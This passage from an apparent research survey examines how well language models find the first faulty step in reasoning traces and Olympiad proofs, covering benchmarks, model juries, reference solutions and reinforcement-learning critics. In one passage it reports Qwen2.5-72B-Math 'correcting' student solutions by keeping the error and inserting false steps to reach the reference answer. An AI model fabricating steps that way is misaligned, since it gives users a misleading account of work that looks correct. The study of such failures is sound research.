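| Model | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.9 | 65.6 | 47.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.8 | 54.1 | 43.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, range of three runs | 39.8–40.5 | 43.2–46.9 | 37.9–39.7 |

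GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 beat GPT-4-turbo's 40.8, but not by much for models released about two years later. gpt-oss-120b, one of the strongest models on ProcessBench, scored slightly lower than GPT-4-turbo. A panel of three copies of gpt-oss-120b that debated their findings reached 47.9, about the same as GPT-5.4. Wang and colleagues believe that part of the improvement over the 2025 scores comes from the new prompt, which includes instructions to list defects in detail with evidence and a severity rating.

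GPT-5.4's macro-F1 is also very close to GPT-5's 47.0 on single sentences. The labels and the number of traces differ too much for a proper comparison, but there is no sign that dividing a trace into large sections lowers scores.

DeltaBench's scoring rules hide some false alarms because they discard anything a checker flags after the last annotated section. Wang and colleagues pooled the sections of all traces and found that GPT-5.4's F1 fell from 46.2 under DeltaBench's rules to 26.9 when they kept every flag. With every flag kept, the model flagged 62.5% of the sections that counted as faulty and about 39% of the rest, the latter calculated from the published figures. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real errors if the annotators marked the end of a trace less thoroughly.

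GPT-5.4's balanced F1, calculated over sections, was 61.8. Flagging half of all sections at random would give about 50. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 by the same measure on a set of Olympiad proofs, so it is not a poor checker in general. Either long exploratory traces are much harder to check than finished proofs, or DeltaBench's labels often differ from what a careful reader would call an error. The available results don't show which explanation is correct.

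The finding by He and colleagues that models struggle to locate errors in long traces therefore still holds for models as recent as GPT-5.4, though it is unclear how much the labels contribute to the low scores. The evidence is weaker for their finding that reasoning models have no advantage, because it comes from a handful of early models, a prompt that several of them did not follow properly, and a score that rises when a checker flags more errors. The newer scores don't overturn that finding, because Wang and colleagues ran no chat model on DeltaBench for comparison.

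The fairest comparison in the original results is between R1 and DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek built both on the same base model. R1 scored about one point higher in macro-F1 but two points lower at identifying the first faulty section. R1's score includes traces that it wrote itself, which it judged less well than other models' traces, so the comparison may slightly understate its ability. On ProcessBench, later versions of the two models were about 11 points apart.

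## Olympiad proofs written by frontier models

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025) tested whether models can find the errors in Olympiad proofs written by the strongest models of the time. One bad step can invalidate a whole proof, whereas a wrong turn in a DeltaBench trace may do no harm because the trace is only a draft. The proofs also usually have no final answer to check against a key. Reasoning models did much better than chat models here, unlike on DeltaBench, but even GPT-5 scored well below what the best models reach on ProcessBench.

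### The proofs and their labels

Pandit and colleagues collected 80 competition problems published since 2024, nearly half of them from the shortlists of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all running as reasoning models, each wrote one solution per problem and divided it into steps. The researchers removed broken outputs and solutions with only a few long, dense steps, which left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. About 78.5% of the solutions answer open-ended problems, mostly proofs, so a checker can't pass or fail them by remembering the answer.

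Labelling took more than 500 hours. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Grading a solution took an average of 90 minutes, and three rounds of review followed. The annotators had the official solutions and could use the web, mathematical software and language models. Pandit and colleagues do not report how often the annotators agreed before the reviews.

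A step fails if it is wrong, lacks sufficient justification, or builds on an earlier step that failed. Valid algebra therefore fails if it uses a wrong number from an earlier step, whereas ProcessBench leaves such steps unlabelled. By this standard, 780 steps fail, and 158 of the 200 solutions contain at least one. Only four of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions are fully correct.

When a whole proof overlooks a case, no written step contains the mistake, so the annotators mark the last step. A checker that marks the step where the proof divides into cases gets no credit, even though it may have correctly identified the omission. The prompt for the first-error task doesn't explain this convention or mention insufficient justification, so some of the models' misses may come from rules given only to the annotators.

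### Scores on the first-error task

All the reasoning models ran at their highest reasoning effort. The table shows how often each checker accepted a correct solution and how often it named the step where a faulty one went wrong.

| Model | Correct solutions accepted (%) | Faulty solutions, error located (%) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 78.6 | 62.7 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B (reasoning) | 78.6 | 49.4 | 60.6 |
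| o3 (reasoning) | 73.8 | 46.8 | 57.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 76.2 | 32.3 | 45.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 81.0 | 25.9 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (PRM) | 55.6 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 (chat) | 92.9 | 12.0 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (chat) | 97.6 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 36 points higher than GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released the same year. The best chat model, Kimi K2, reached 31.4. A few reasoning models did no better, such as Qwen3-32B with 26.8, so a long reasoning phase isn't enough by itself. Small differences in the table mean little, since there are only 42 correct solutions and each one shifts the acceptance rate by 2.4 points.

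Some of these checkers had looked competent on ProcessBench, where Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3. gpt-oss-120B also lost about 25 points, although its ProcessBench score of about 86 came from a vote over eight attempts. The problems here are harder, the models writing the solutions are stronger and the standard of justification is stricter, and this comparison can't separate their effects. The number of steps can't explain the drop, because these solutions average about nine steps, much like the harder ones in ProcessBench. PRMs are also at a disadvantage because, as Pandit and colleagues point out, they learn whether a step could lead to a correct short answer, which is a poor guide to whether a proof is valid.

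Pandit and colleagues treat 50 as the level of random guessing and place the PRMs far below it, which is too harsh for the first-error task. A checker that accepted a random half of the solutions and picked a random step in the rest would score only about 10, because it would usually pick the wrong step.

### Why weak checkers accept almost everything

Llama's 2.5 looks like complete failure, but its average accuracy on correct and faulty solutions was 49.4%. The two figures together reveal what it did. If *a* and *b* are its accuracies on the two classes, then

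*a* + *b* = 98.88 and 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*) = 2.50

so *ab* is about 123.6, and the only two numbers with that sum and product are about 97.6 and 1.3. The detailed results confirm that the high figure belongs to the correct solutions. Llama accepted 41 of the 42 correct solutions and located the error in two of the 158 faulty ones.

Other weak checkers show a similar pattern when they label every step. Lower-ranked checkers accept correct steps about as often as higher-ranked ones, but they reject far fewer faulty steps. GPT-5 accepted 94% of the correct steps and rejected 79% of the faulty ones. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 98% and rejected 44%. GPT-4.1 also accepted 98% but rejected only 14%, and Llama rejected 10%.

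The likely reason is that a checker answers "correct" when it finds no error. The errors that weak chat models made in ProcessBench solutions were often elementary enough for Llama to detect. A frontier model's proof reads fluently even where it fails, so a checker has to follow the argument closely to find the error. The ranking also roughly matches how well the models solve such problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking may require some solving ability.

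### How the request changes the result

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the opposite problem on the first-error task and rejected almost half of the correct solutions. Pandit and colleagues also located the first error by asking the models for a yes or no on every step and taking the first "no" as the answer. In the table below, the accuracies for this second method are calculated from the published averages and F1 scores with the same algebra used for Llama's.

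| Model | Request | Correct solutions accepted (%) | Error located (%) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Name the first error | 78.6 | 62.7 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5 | Label every step | 85.7 | 67.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Name the first error | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Label every step | 81.0 | 51.3 | 62.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Name the first error | 52.4 | 39.9 | 45.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Label every step | 90.5 | 42.4 | 57.8 |
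| Seed-OSS-36B | Name the first error | 88.1 | 30.4 | 45.2 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Label every step | 97.6 | 20.3 | 33.6 |

Balanced F1 rose for 12 of the 23 critics and fell for 11. Pandit and colleagues think that labelling every step makes a model inspect each one more closely, which helps if it is a capable checker. GPT-5 fits this account because it improved at both locating errors and accepting correct solutions. Gemini does not fit, because it located slightly fewer errors than before and its whole gain of ten points came from accepting correct solutions it had previously rejected.

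A simpler explanation fits Gemini, gpt-oss-20B and Seed-OSS-36B, a model from ByteDance. The first-error prompt begins with an instruction to identify the first incorrect step, which may suggest that there is one. The per-step prompt has no such instruction, and all three models were more lenient with it. Gemini and gpt-oss-20B benefited because they had been raising many false alarms. Seed-OSS-36B was already lenient, and it now missed a third of the errors it had found with the first-error prompt.

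The per-step answers also show that the best checkers usually detect that a proof is faulty but have more trouble locating the error. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* distinguishes accepting a faulty solution from rejecting it at the wrong step. GPT-5 accepted 6% of the faulty solutions and, in another 26%, flagged a step other than the annotators' first error. For Gemini, the figures are about 9% and 39%. Some of these wrong locations may come from the convention for omitted cases, and others may be objections to sound steps in proofs that happened to be faulty.

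### Juries of models

In August 2026 Wang and colleagues returned to the same 200 solutions to test newer models and panels of models, which they call juries. They measured balanced F1 over all steps, which usually gives higher scores than measuring it on only the first error. GPT-5 had scored 85.8 on this measure in 2025.

GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 with the original per-step prompt, which shows no sign of progress over GPT-5. The labels may explain some of the remaining disagreements, or GPT-5.4 may be no better at this task. Wang and colleagues ran everything else with the more detailed prompt they also used on DeltaBench. With that prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. Opus was usually right when it flagged a step, but it flagged only 62.5% of the faulty steps.

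A juror reported a defect in step 3 of a proof about sequences of positive integers. The step claims that every root of *r*ᵏ + *r*ᵏ⁻¹ + … + *r* − *k* = 0 other than *r* = 1 has absolute value below 1. For *k* = 2, however, the left side factors as (*r* − 1)(*r* + 2), so −2 is also a root. The proof had only ruled out other roots with absolute value exactly 1, and the rest of the argument depends on the false claim.

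The jurors first read a solution independently and list its defects. Wang and colleagues then combine the lists in one of two ways. In consolidation, a single model rereads the solution alongside all the lists and decides which defects are real. In deliberation, the jurors debate, while a moderator model chooses who speaks and what they should address, then writes the verdict. The moderator sees only the debate, not the problem or the proof, so that it can't easily steer the jury towards its own opinion.

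| Jury | Best member alone | Every step that any juror flagged | Majority vote | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five strong models, including GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | 81.5 | 75.0 | 84.4 |
| The same without GPT-5.4 | 73.7 | 82.0 | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| Five large open models | 69.4 | 79.3 | 59.3 | 80.2 |
| Five small and medium open models | 65.4 | 79.4 | 54.9 | 80.8 |

The best of the small and medium models flagged 50.3% of the faulty steps by itself, while the jury flagged 77.4%. Most of the improvement comes from pooling the jurors' lists of flagged steps, and debate adds little. Majority voting does badly because jurors seldom flag the same steps, so a vote discards many correct findings.

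Deliberation also helps when the jurors are copies of the same model. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored between 67.3 and 69.3 alone and 82.3 after deliberation, so the model could find many of the errors that a single copy missed. The size of the gain depends partly on the prompt, however. In the original study, a single gpt-oss-120b scored 74.6 with the plain per-step prompt, so the jury's advantage over the model's best single score is closer to 8 points than 13. The jury still cost much less than Opus 4.6 ($12.35 for all 200 solutions, compared with $79.13), though it used over seven times as many tokens.

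These scores measure only which steps a jury flags, not whether its explanations are right. Wang and colleagues tested the explanations indirectly on a different set of problems, from AIME, a competition with numerical answers. A jury flagged 877 solutions by the model nemotron-3-super, 57.6% of which had the right answer. When the model tried again, it got 71.2% right if given only the numbers of the flagged steps, and 76.2% if also given descriptions and severity ratings. The difference suggests that the descriptions contain useful information beyond the location. The test did not include a plain retry for comparison, so it is unclear how much the locations themselves contributed.

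*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a stricter test that requires a checker to locate an error and correctly explain it. The test covers 16 AI-written proofs that mathematicians had refereed. The proofs contain only 24 separate errors, so each one changes the share found by about four percentage points. *FaithSieve* (2026), which adds evidence from formal verification, keeps the usual task of finding the first error and reports accuracy on the verdict separately from accuracy in locating the exact step.

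### Grading whole proofs

Many other studies ask a model only to grade a proof or judge whether it passes, without locating any error, so their results aren't comparable with Hard2Verify's scores for finding the first error.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader, ProofAutoGrader, with human experts. Across 170 internal systems, their scores had a correlation of 0.87. That is good enough to rank systems, but errors on single proofs can cancel out in a system's overall score, and the paper recommends keeping human checks for individual grades. *Hyperagents* (2026) found that ProofAutoGrader marked 98 proofs as correct that humans had graded "almost correct". An improved version found by an automatic search reduced this to 70 but recognised fewer of the fully correct proofs.

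Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested finer distinctions by inserting errors into official solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. This produced 48 solutions that deserved grades from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences most and is 1 for identical grades and about 0 for chance agreement. Two human annotators reached 0.76. Models given the official solution and marking scheme stayed below 0.70, and no model exceeded 0.53 without them. Grading without these materials is closer to Hard2Verify, where the checkers see only the problem and the solution.

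As on Hard2Verify, the models often graded too leniently. Even with the marking scheme and a vote over 16 attempts, Gemini 3 Pro's grades were about 1.4 points too high on average and Kimi K2.5's more than 2 points too high, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash was slightly too strict. Ospanov and colleagues also had a model defend each possible grade and then judge which defence was fairest. This raised Gemini's agreement from 0.46 to 0.63 but left DeepSeek-V4-Flash's at 0.66. These figures are only a rough guide to how models grade natural mistakes, because there were just 48 solutions and people planted the errors.

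Cheaper models may also be able to grade proofs when given a reference solution. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges a correct proof and a grading rubric and asked for a pass or fail. On 200 proofs, gpt-oss-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were statistically no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at matching human decisions. Requiring three cheap judges to agree made a pass more reliable, but humans had still failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three passed. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) decided against small and cheap judges, including gpt-oss-120B, because it found them either too inaccurate or biased towards the proofs of certain models.

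Research mathematics often has no reference proof to give a judge. In *LemmaBench* (2026), models proved lemmas from recent research and other models judged the proofs. Expert mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs that a model judge had accepted and agreed with the judge on 67% to 83% of them, depending on which model wrote the proof. The review didn't include rejected proofs, so it doesn't show how often the judges rejected correct ones.

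## Experiments that vary thinking or information

o1-mini beat GPT-4o by 26 points on ProcessBench, and o3 beat GPT-4.1 by 36 points on Hard2Verify. Neither result shows what caused the difference, because the models in each pair may differ in size, training data and mathematical skill as well as in how long they think.

Reasoning models' gains in locating errors have at least four possible causes. A long reasoning phase lets a model check each step in detail. It also lets the model solve the problem itself and compare its solution with the trace. Training on mathematics may have improved the model's mathematical ability, so that it would find more errors even without long reasoning. Finally, the model may have memorized the answer to a public problem during training. The cause matters because a checker that relies on solving the problem will do poorly on problems it can't solve, and one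 that relies on memory will do poorly on new ones.

### Reasoning effort on Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues ran three models on their Olympiad proofs at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The models labelled every step, and the table gives balanced F1 over all steps.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 59.7 | 61.8 | 70.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.5 | 64.2 | 74.6 |
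| GPT-5 | 76.3 | 83.0 | 85.8 |

Each model gained between 9 and 13 points from low to high effort. The effort setting doesn't change what a model learned in training, so this is fairly direct evidence that thinking for longer helps. Longer thinking can even make up for smaller size, since gpt-oss-20B at high effort scored almost seven points more than the much larger gpt-oss-120B at medium effort. But effort doesn't explain all the differences between models, because GPT-5 at low effort scored higher than gpt-oss-120B at high effort.

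GPT-5 improved mostly between low and medium effort, while the two gpt-oss models improved mostly between medium and high. The gpt-oss models' gains of two to three points from low to medium could be noise, since Wang and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b three times at a single effort level and the results differed by two points.

A model can also raise its balanced F1 by objecting more often, without understanding the proofs any better. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 98% of the correct steps in these proofs and rejected 44% of the faulty ones, for a balanced F1 of about 61. If it had also rejected a random fifth of the steps it accepted, it would have scored about 65. More frequent objections could therefore account for a few points of the improvement with effort, but probably not for 9 to 13.

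### Majority votes over short attempts

A developer can also use more computation by running a model several times. Pandit and colleagues collected 32 low-effort attempts by gpt-oss-20B on each solution. They drew between 4 and 16 of these at random, took a majority vote on each step, and repeated this ten times for each number of attempts. Voting hardly improved on the single-attempt score of 59.7 and stayed far below the 70.9 the model scored at high effort.

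Pandit and colleagues suggest that a model has to check a proof's steps in order, so spending more time on each step helps more than making several rushed judgements.

Another possible explanation for the result is that majority voting discards errors that a model finds only some of the time. Suppose each attempt independently has a 30% chance of flagging a faulty step. A majority of 15 attempts will then flag it only about 5% of the time. If the chance is 70%, the majority will flag it about 95% of the time. Voting makes a model more consistent, but the gains on steps it usually flags can be canceled by the losses on steps it usually misses.

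The jury results on Hard2Verify support this explanation, because a majority vote discarded many correct findings there too, even though Wang and colleagues ran all the jurors at high effort. But the gains from debate don't refute the sequential account, because jurors who reread the proof and respond to one another also think for longer.

Several experiments could separate the two explanations. One would keep the low-effort attempts and flag a step whenever, say, a quarter of them did. If gpt-oss-20B came close to 70.9, the problem would lie in the voting rule. Another would ask the model about one step at a time, also at low effort. If the benefit comes from more time for each step, separate requests should recover much of it. The attempts would also need to use the same total tokens as a high-effort run, or one method might score higher just by using more computation.

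### Turning thinking on and off

Few studies compare the same model with and without thinking on a first-error task. The closest comparisons are between the two Qwen3 models that von Recum and colleagues ran on BIG-Bench Mistake, and between DeepSeek's R1 and V3. In each pair, the thinking model was well ahead on some tests and about level on others. But the models in each pair also had different training after the base model, so thinking time wasn't the only difference.

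*LSR-Ben* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. It tests whether models can judge each step of logical and scientific reasoning, and switches slow thinking on and off in seven models, including GPT-5.5. Thinking improved error detection overall but worked less well for analogical reasoning, which *LSR-Ben* attributes to overthinking. Even with thinking, the best scores remained low. On *AgentProcessBench*, most thinking models also beat their non-thinking counterparts, though GPT-5.2-Chat did better than its thinking variant on tool use over several turns.

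Other studies score only the final judgement. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a judge got 16.6% of the reasoning items right with thinking but wrong without it, and the reverse was true of 1.7%. In ordinary chat, the figures were 2.7% and 1.8%. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) examined individual cases and similarly found that thinking helped in mathematics and coding, where a judge often has to check intermediate steps, but added little when the right choice was apparent on the surface. In some cases thinking hurt, because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

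Thinking can also reduce accuracy in mathematics. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of mathematical solutions and varied the number of tokens they could write. With a limit of 10 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B correctly judged 96.1% of the solutions to GSM8K problems and 96.0% on GSM-Plus, a related set of problems. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its accuracy fell to 92.9% and 85.5%. The new mistakes were concentrated in solutions with partly correct reasoning but a wrong answer, where the model followed the plausible steps and accepted them.

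This warning applies more to small chat models than to reasoning models. Qwen2.5-3B had no training in long reasoning like R1's, so a larger budget let it write more but did not necessarily make it test claims. Its 96% with 10 tokens is also odd, because 10 tokens are too few to write out a check of a multi-step solution. The model may have recognised the answers, or the mix of correct and wrong solutions may have made the task easy. In either case, a verdict that a model can reach in 10 tokens is a poor guide to what it needs to locate an error.

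### Giving the checker the solution

If models miss errors mainly because they can't solve the problem, a reference solution should help them a great deal. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested this on two sets of faulty solutions. VtG, from *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (2024), has 1,002 attempts at grade-school problems, with an average of 5.9 steps. The test portion of PRM800K has 2,077 solutions to harder competition problems, with an average of 13.3 steps.

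None of the six models was a reasoning model. Three were general Llama models and one was GPT-4o. The other two were Qwen2.5-72B-Math, which Alibaba tuned to solve mathematical problems, and LearnLM-1.5-Pro, which Google tuned for teaching. Each model had to name the first faulty step in a student's solution under three conditions: with only the problem and the student's solution, with the reference solution added, and with a corrected version of the student's own solution added instead.

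| Model | VtG: no reference (%) | VtG: reference (%) | VtG: corrected version (%) | PRM800K: no reference (%) | PRM800K: reference (%) | PRM800K: corrected version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 49.1 | 58.0 | 64.2 | 24.5 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
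| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

Choosing a step at random would give 18.3% accuracy on VtG and 9.5% on PRM800K. Every solution contains an error, so these accuracies don't measure false alarms and aren't comparable with balanced F1.

The reference solution helped in all but one case, usually by 4 to 15 points. But even with it, no model located more than about half of the errors in PRM800K. Not knowing the solution explains some of these models' misses, but not most of them. The title's claim that language models "cannot" spot errors is too strong, since the best models found almost two thirds of the errors in VtG. The study also doesn't cover models that think at length.

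A reference solution is hard to use when it takes a different route from the student's. In one VtG problem, about the number of kitchens in a space station, the student introduces an unknown *x* and takes six steps, while the reference works directly with the numbers and takes three. The two solutions share no intermediate values until the student's fourth step, so a checker can't find the error just by comparing them line by line.

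Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had each model rewrite the student's solution before looking for the error. The model saw the reference, kept the student's method and changed only what it needed to. In the kitchen problem, the rewrite shows that the student correctly calculated the number of kitchens in each cylindrical structure but never calculated the total. This step added almost 12 points for Llama3-70B on VtG and about 8 for Llama3.1-405B on PRM800K. It did little for GPT-4o and LearnLM on VtG, where they had already reached about 64% with the reference alone.

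Writing the corrected version adds reasoning as well as information. A model has to go through the student's solution and decide where it needs to change, which is already most of the work of locating the error. Part of the gain may therefore come from the extra reasoning. The experiment has no condition in which a model does a comparable amount of reasoning without writing a correction.

When correcting student solutions, Qwen2.5-72B-Math sometimes left the student's error in place and added false steps later to reach the reference answer. These "corrected" solutions were worse than no help, even though the model could solve the same problems on its own.

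By contrast, reference solutions did not improve the results of the reasoning models gpt-oss-120b and R1 on ProcessBench. The models may already solve most of those problems while checking, or may have memorized the answers.

A reference solution can add more when a proof is harder. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader without a reference solution or marking scheme scored weak proofs an average of 1.7 points too high on a scale of 0 to 7. Of the 20 proofs whose grades differed most with and without these materials, 80% were presented in a sophisticated way but had a fundamental logical error. *RefGrader* (2025) also found that a model grading in a single turn was too generous to weak and partly correct proofs. A multi-step procedure with reference solutions did substantially better, but it added both information and reasoning. Both studies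 graded whole proofs, so they don't show whether the graders would have located the errors.

### Solving the problem and comparing

A checker that has no reference can write its own. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that models often do this without being told to. They had 15 models, mostly small or medium-sized chat models, solve problems and judge one another's solutions. The mathematics part used 2,347 problems from eight public test sets. A judgement counted as right if it accepted a solution with a correct final answer or rejected one with an incorrect final answer.

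Solving the problem and comparing answers fails when the checker's own answer is wrong. Models accepted fewer correct solutions as problems became harder, but their ability to reject wrong ones showed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues had another language model look for mistakes in the checkers' answers. On hard problems, it found a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where a checker had rejected a correct solution. Solving and comparing is therefore a common cause of false rejections, though most must have other causes.

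Models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging solutions. On problems of medium difficulty, the correlation between the two skills across models was above 0.9. On hard mathematical problems, judging accuracy (averaged over correct and wrong solutions) levelled off at around 65% as models became more capable.

Srivatsa and colleagues found that whether a model could solve a problem was only weakly related to whether it located the error (a correlation below 0.2). Qwen2.5-72B-Math solved 87% of the PRM800K problems, more than any other model they tested, but located only 22% of the errors without a reference. GPT-4o solved 76% and located 39%.

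The two studies measured different things, which probably explains much of the conflict. Zhou and colleagues scored verdicts, and solving skill is enough for those because a model that solves a problem correctly can reject a solution with a different final answer without reading the steps. Locating the error takes more, because the model has to follow someone else's method. Srivatsa and colleagues also pooled all three conditions, and a model given a reference solution has less need to solve the problem itself.

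The kind of error in a solution also affects whether a checker catches it. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by the weak model Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models more often contradict themselves or make basic mistakes, which a checker can notice without solving the problem. Stronger models make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so a checker that doesn't solve the problem or test the early step has little evidence of the error.

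### Checking steps and writing them

Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own solutions to Hard2Verify problems. For each solution, they calculated the share of steps the model wrote correctly and the share it labelled correctly. The share labelled correctly was higher for all but a few problems. They take this as a hopeful sign that a checker may not need to be as capable as the model whose work it checks.

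The comparison sets a low bar, however. If a checker accepts every step, the share of steps it labels correctly equals the share that are correct. It can exceed that share by catching a few errors without raising many false alarms. In the whole dataset, 58% of the steps are correct. GPT-4.1 rejected only 14% of the faulty steps, but it still labelled about 63% of all steps correctly because it accepted nearly all the correct ones.

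The labelling rule also helps, because it fails any step that builds on an error. A checker that spots one error can therefore often label several later steps correctly without examining them.

Whole solutions give a more demanding comparison. Only 42 of the 200 solutions have no faulty step, while GPT-5 answered the first-error task correctly for 132 of the 200. This fits the view that finding an error is easier than writing a flawless proof. But three models wrote the solutions, two of them weaker than GPT-5, so the figures can't be used to compare GPT-5's checking with its own solving.

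### Remembered answers

Remembering the answer to a public problem probably helps a model judge whether a solution is right more than it helps the model find the faulty step. Srivatsa and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full solution to each problem, which is similar to remembering it perfectly, and GPT-4o improved by only 9 points on VtG and 4 on PRM800K. Both gains are much smaller than o1-mini's lead over GPT-4o on ProcessBench. This comparison is rough because the datasets and scoring methods differ, and GPT-4o may have already remembered some of the answers.

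Hard2Verify gives better evidence against memory as the main cause. Most of its problems have no short answer to recall, yet o3's lead over GPT-4.1 was larger than o1-mini's over GPT-4o. The effort experiment also suggests that memory isn't the main cause, since GPT-5's training data was the same at every setting. Longer thinking might help a model recall a published proof, but the model would still have to match that proof to a solution that may use another method.

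Researchers could test the role of memory with ProcessBench's existing labels. Of the 759 faulty solutions to Omni-MATH problems, 259 reach the right answer. Remembering the right answer would help a model detect that the other 500 are faulty, but would make it more likely to accept these 259. A model that relied on memory should therefore miss errors much more often in the 259. Some difference would be likely anyway, because an error may be harder to notice when the final answer is still right. The test would also need new problems of similar difficulty that no model could have seen, to separate the two effects.

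## Training critics by reinforcement learning to name the faulty step

The reasoning models compared so far were trained mainly to solve problems and learned to check as a by-product. Developers can also train a model as a critic by giving it thousands of traces whose errors are known and using reinforcement learning to reward it for naming the faulty step. With this training, 7-billion-parameter chat models have gone from missing most errors to performing about as well as GPT-4o on ProcessBench, or somewhat better. They still perform well below large reasoning models that are only prompted to check.

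### From preferred critiques to a correct step number

In 2024 OpenAI trained an early critic, CriticGPT, to find bugs in code. As Nat McAleese and colleagues describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. People then compared critiques of the same code, and a reward model was trained to predict which critique they would prefer. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. On code with naturally occurring bugs, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

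A reward of this kind depends on how convincing a critique is, and a critique can be both convincing and wrong. Many later critics for mathematics use a simpler reward that a program can work out from a label. In *DeepCritic*, training repeats four steps:

1. The critic receives a problem and a solution with numbered steps.
2. It writes its reasoning about each step and ends with the number of the first faulty one, or −1 if it finds none.
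3. A program compares this number with the label and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that the rewarded critiques become more likely.

The program never grades the written reasoning. The model learns to reason in whatever way most often leads to the right number.

### Comparing critiques within a group

DeepCritic and most similar critics use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The critic writes several critiques of the same trace, and GRPO compares each reward with the others in the group:

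advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a critic writes eight critiques of one trace, and each earns a reward of 1 if it names the right step and 0 otherwise. If three are correct, the mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each correct critique has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77. GRPO raises the probability of the words in the three correct critiques and lowers it for the other five.

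A correct critique counts most when the other critiques of the same trace are wrong. If only one of the eight critiques is correct, its advantage is about +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. If seven are correct, each of those gets only +0.38. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the trace has no effect on the model.

Groups without any variation are a practical problem when the critic only answers yes or no. In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to judge one part of a solution at a time, with four critiques per group. Their 7-billion-parameter model soon tended to give the same verdict all four times, and training stalled after about 200 updates. GRPO limits how much changing any one token's probability can improve the training objective in an update. Xiong and colleagues raised the upper limit from 20% to 28%, which let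 unlikely critiques become common faster, and the rewards then kept rising.

### Where the labels come from

The accuracy of the reward depends on the accuracy of the labels. Human labels are the most trusted, but they are expensive and contain some noise, as the disagreements among ProcessBench's experts showed. DeepCritic used 40,700 labelled solutions from PRM800K, whose annotators could also mark a step as neutral if it was not wrong but made no progress. DeepCritic counted neutral steps as correct.

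A strong model can label traces more cheaply, but strong models disagree too. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 label the same solutions to AIME problems. GPT-5-mini marked 19.2% of the steps as wrong, while Opus marked only 10.1%. A critic trained on GPT-5-mini's labels would learn a much stricter standard than one trained on Opus's.

The third method needs problems with known answers but no annotator. A model continues the solution several times from a given step, and a program counts how many continuations reach the right answer. Under a common rule, the step is labeled correct if at least one does. The count measures whether the model can still reach the answer from that step, not whether the step is correct.

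Suppose a step is wrong, but in each continuation the model has a 10% chance of noticing and repairing the error. With eight continuations, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, in which case the faulty step is labelled correct. With 16 continuations the chance rises to about 81%, so more sampling makes this mistake more common. The model can also hide the error by guessing the answer or making a second mistake that cancels the first. Conversely, a correct step can be labelled faulty when the rest of the problem is hard. If each continuation has only a 5% chance of success, all eight fail about 66% of the time.

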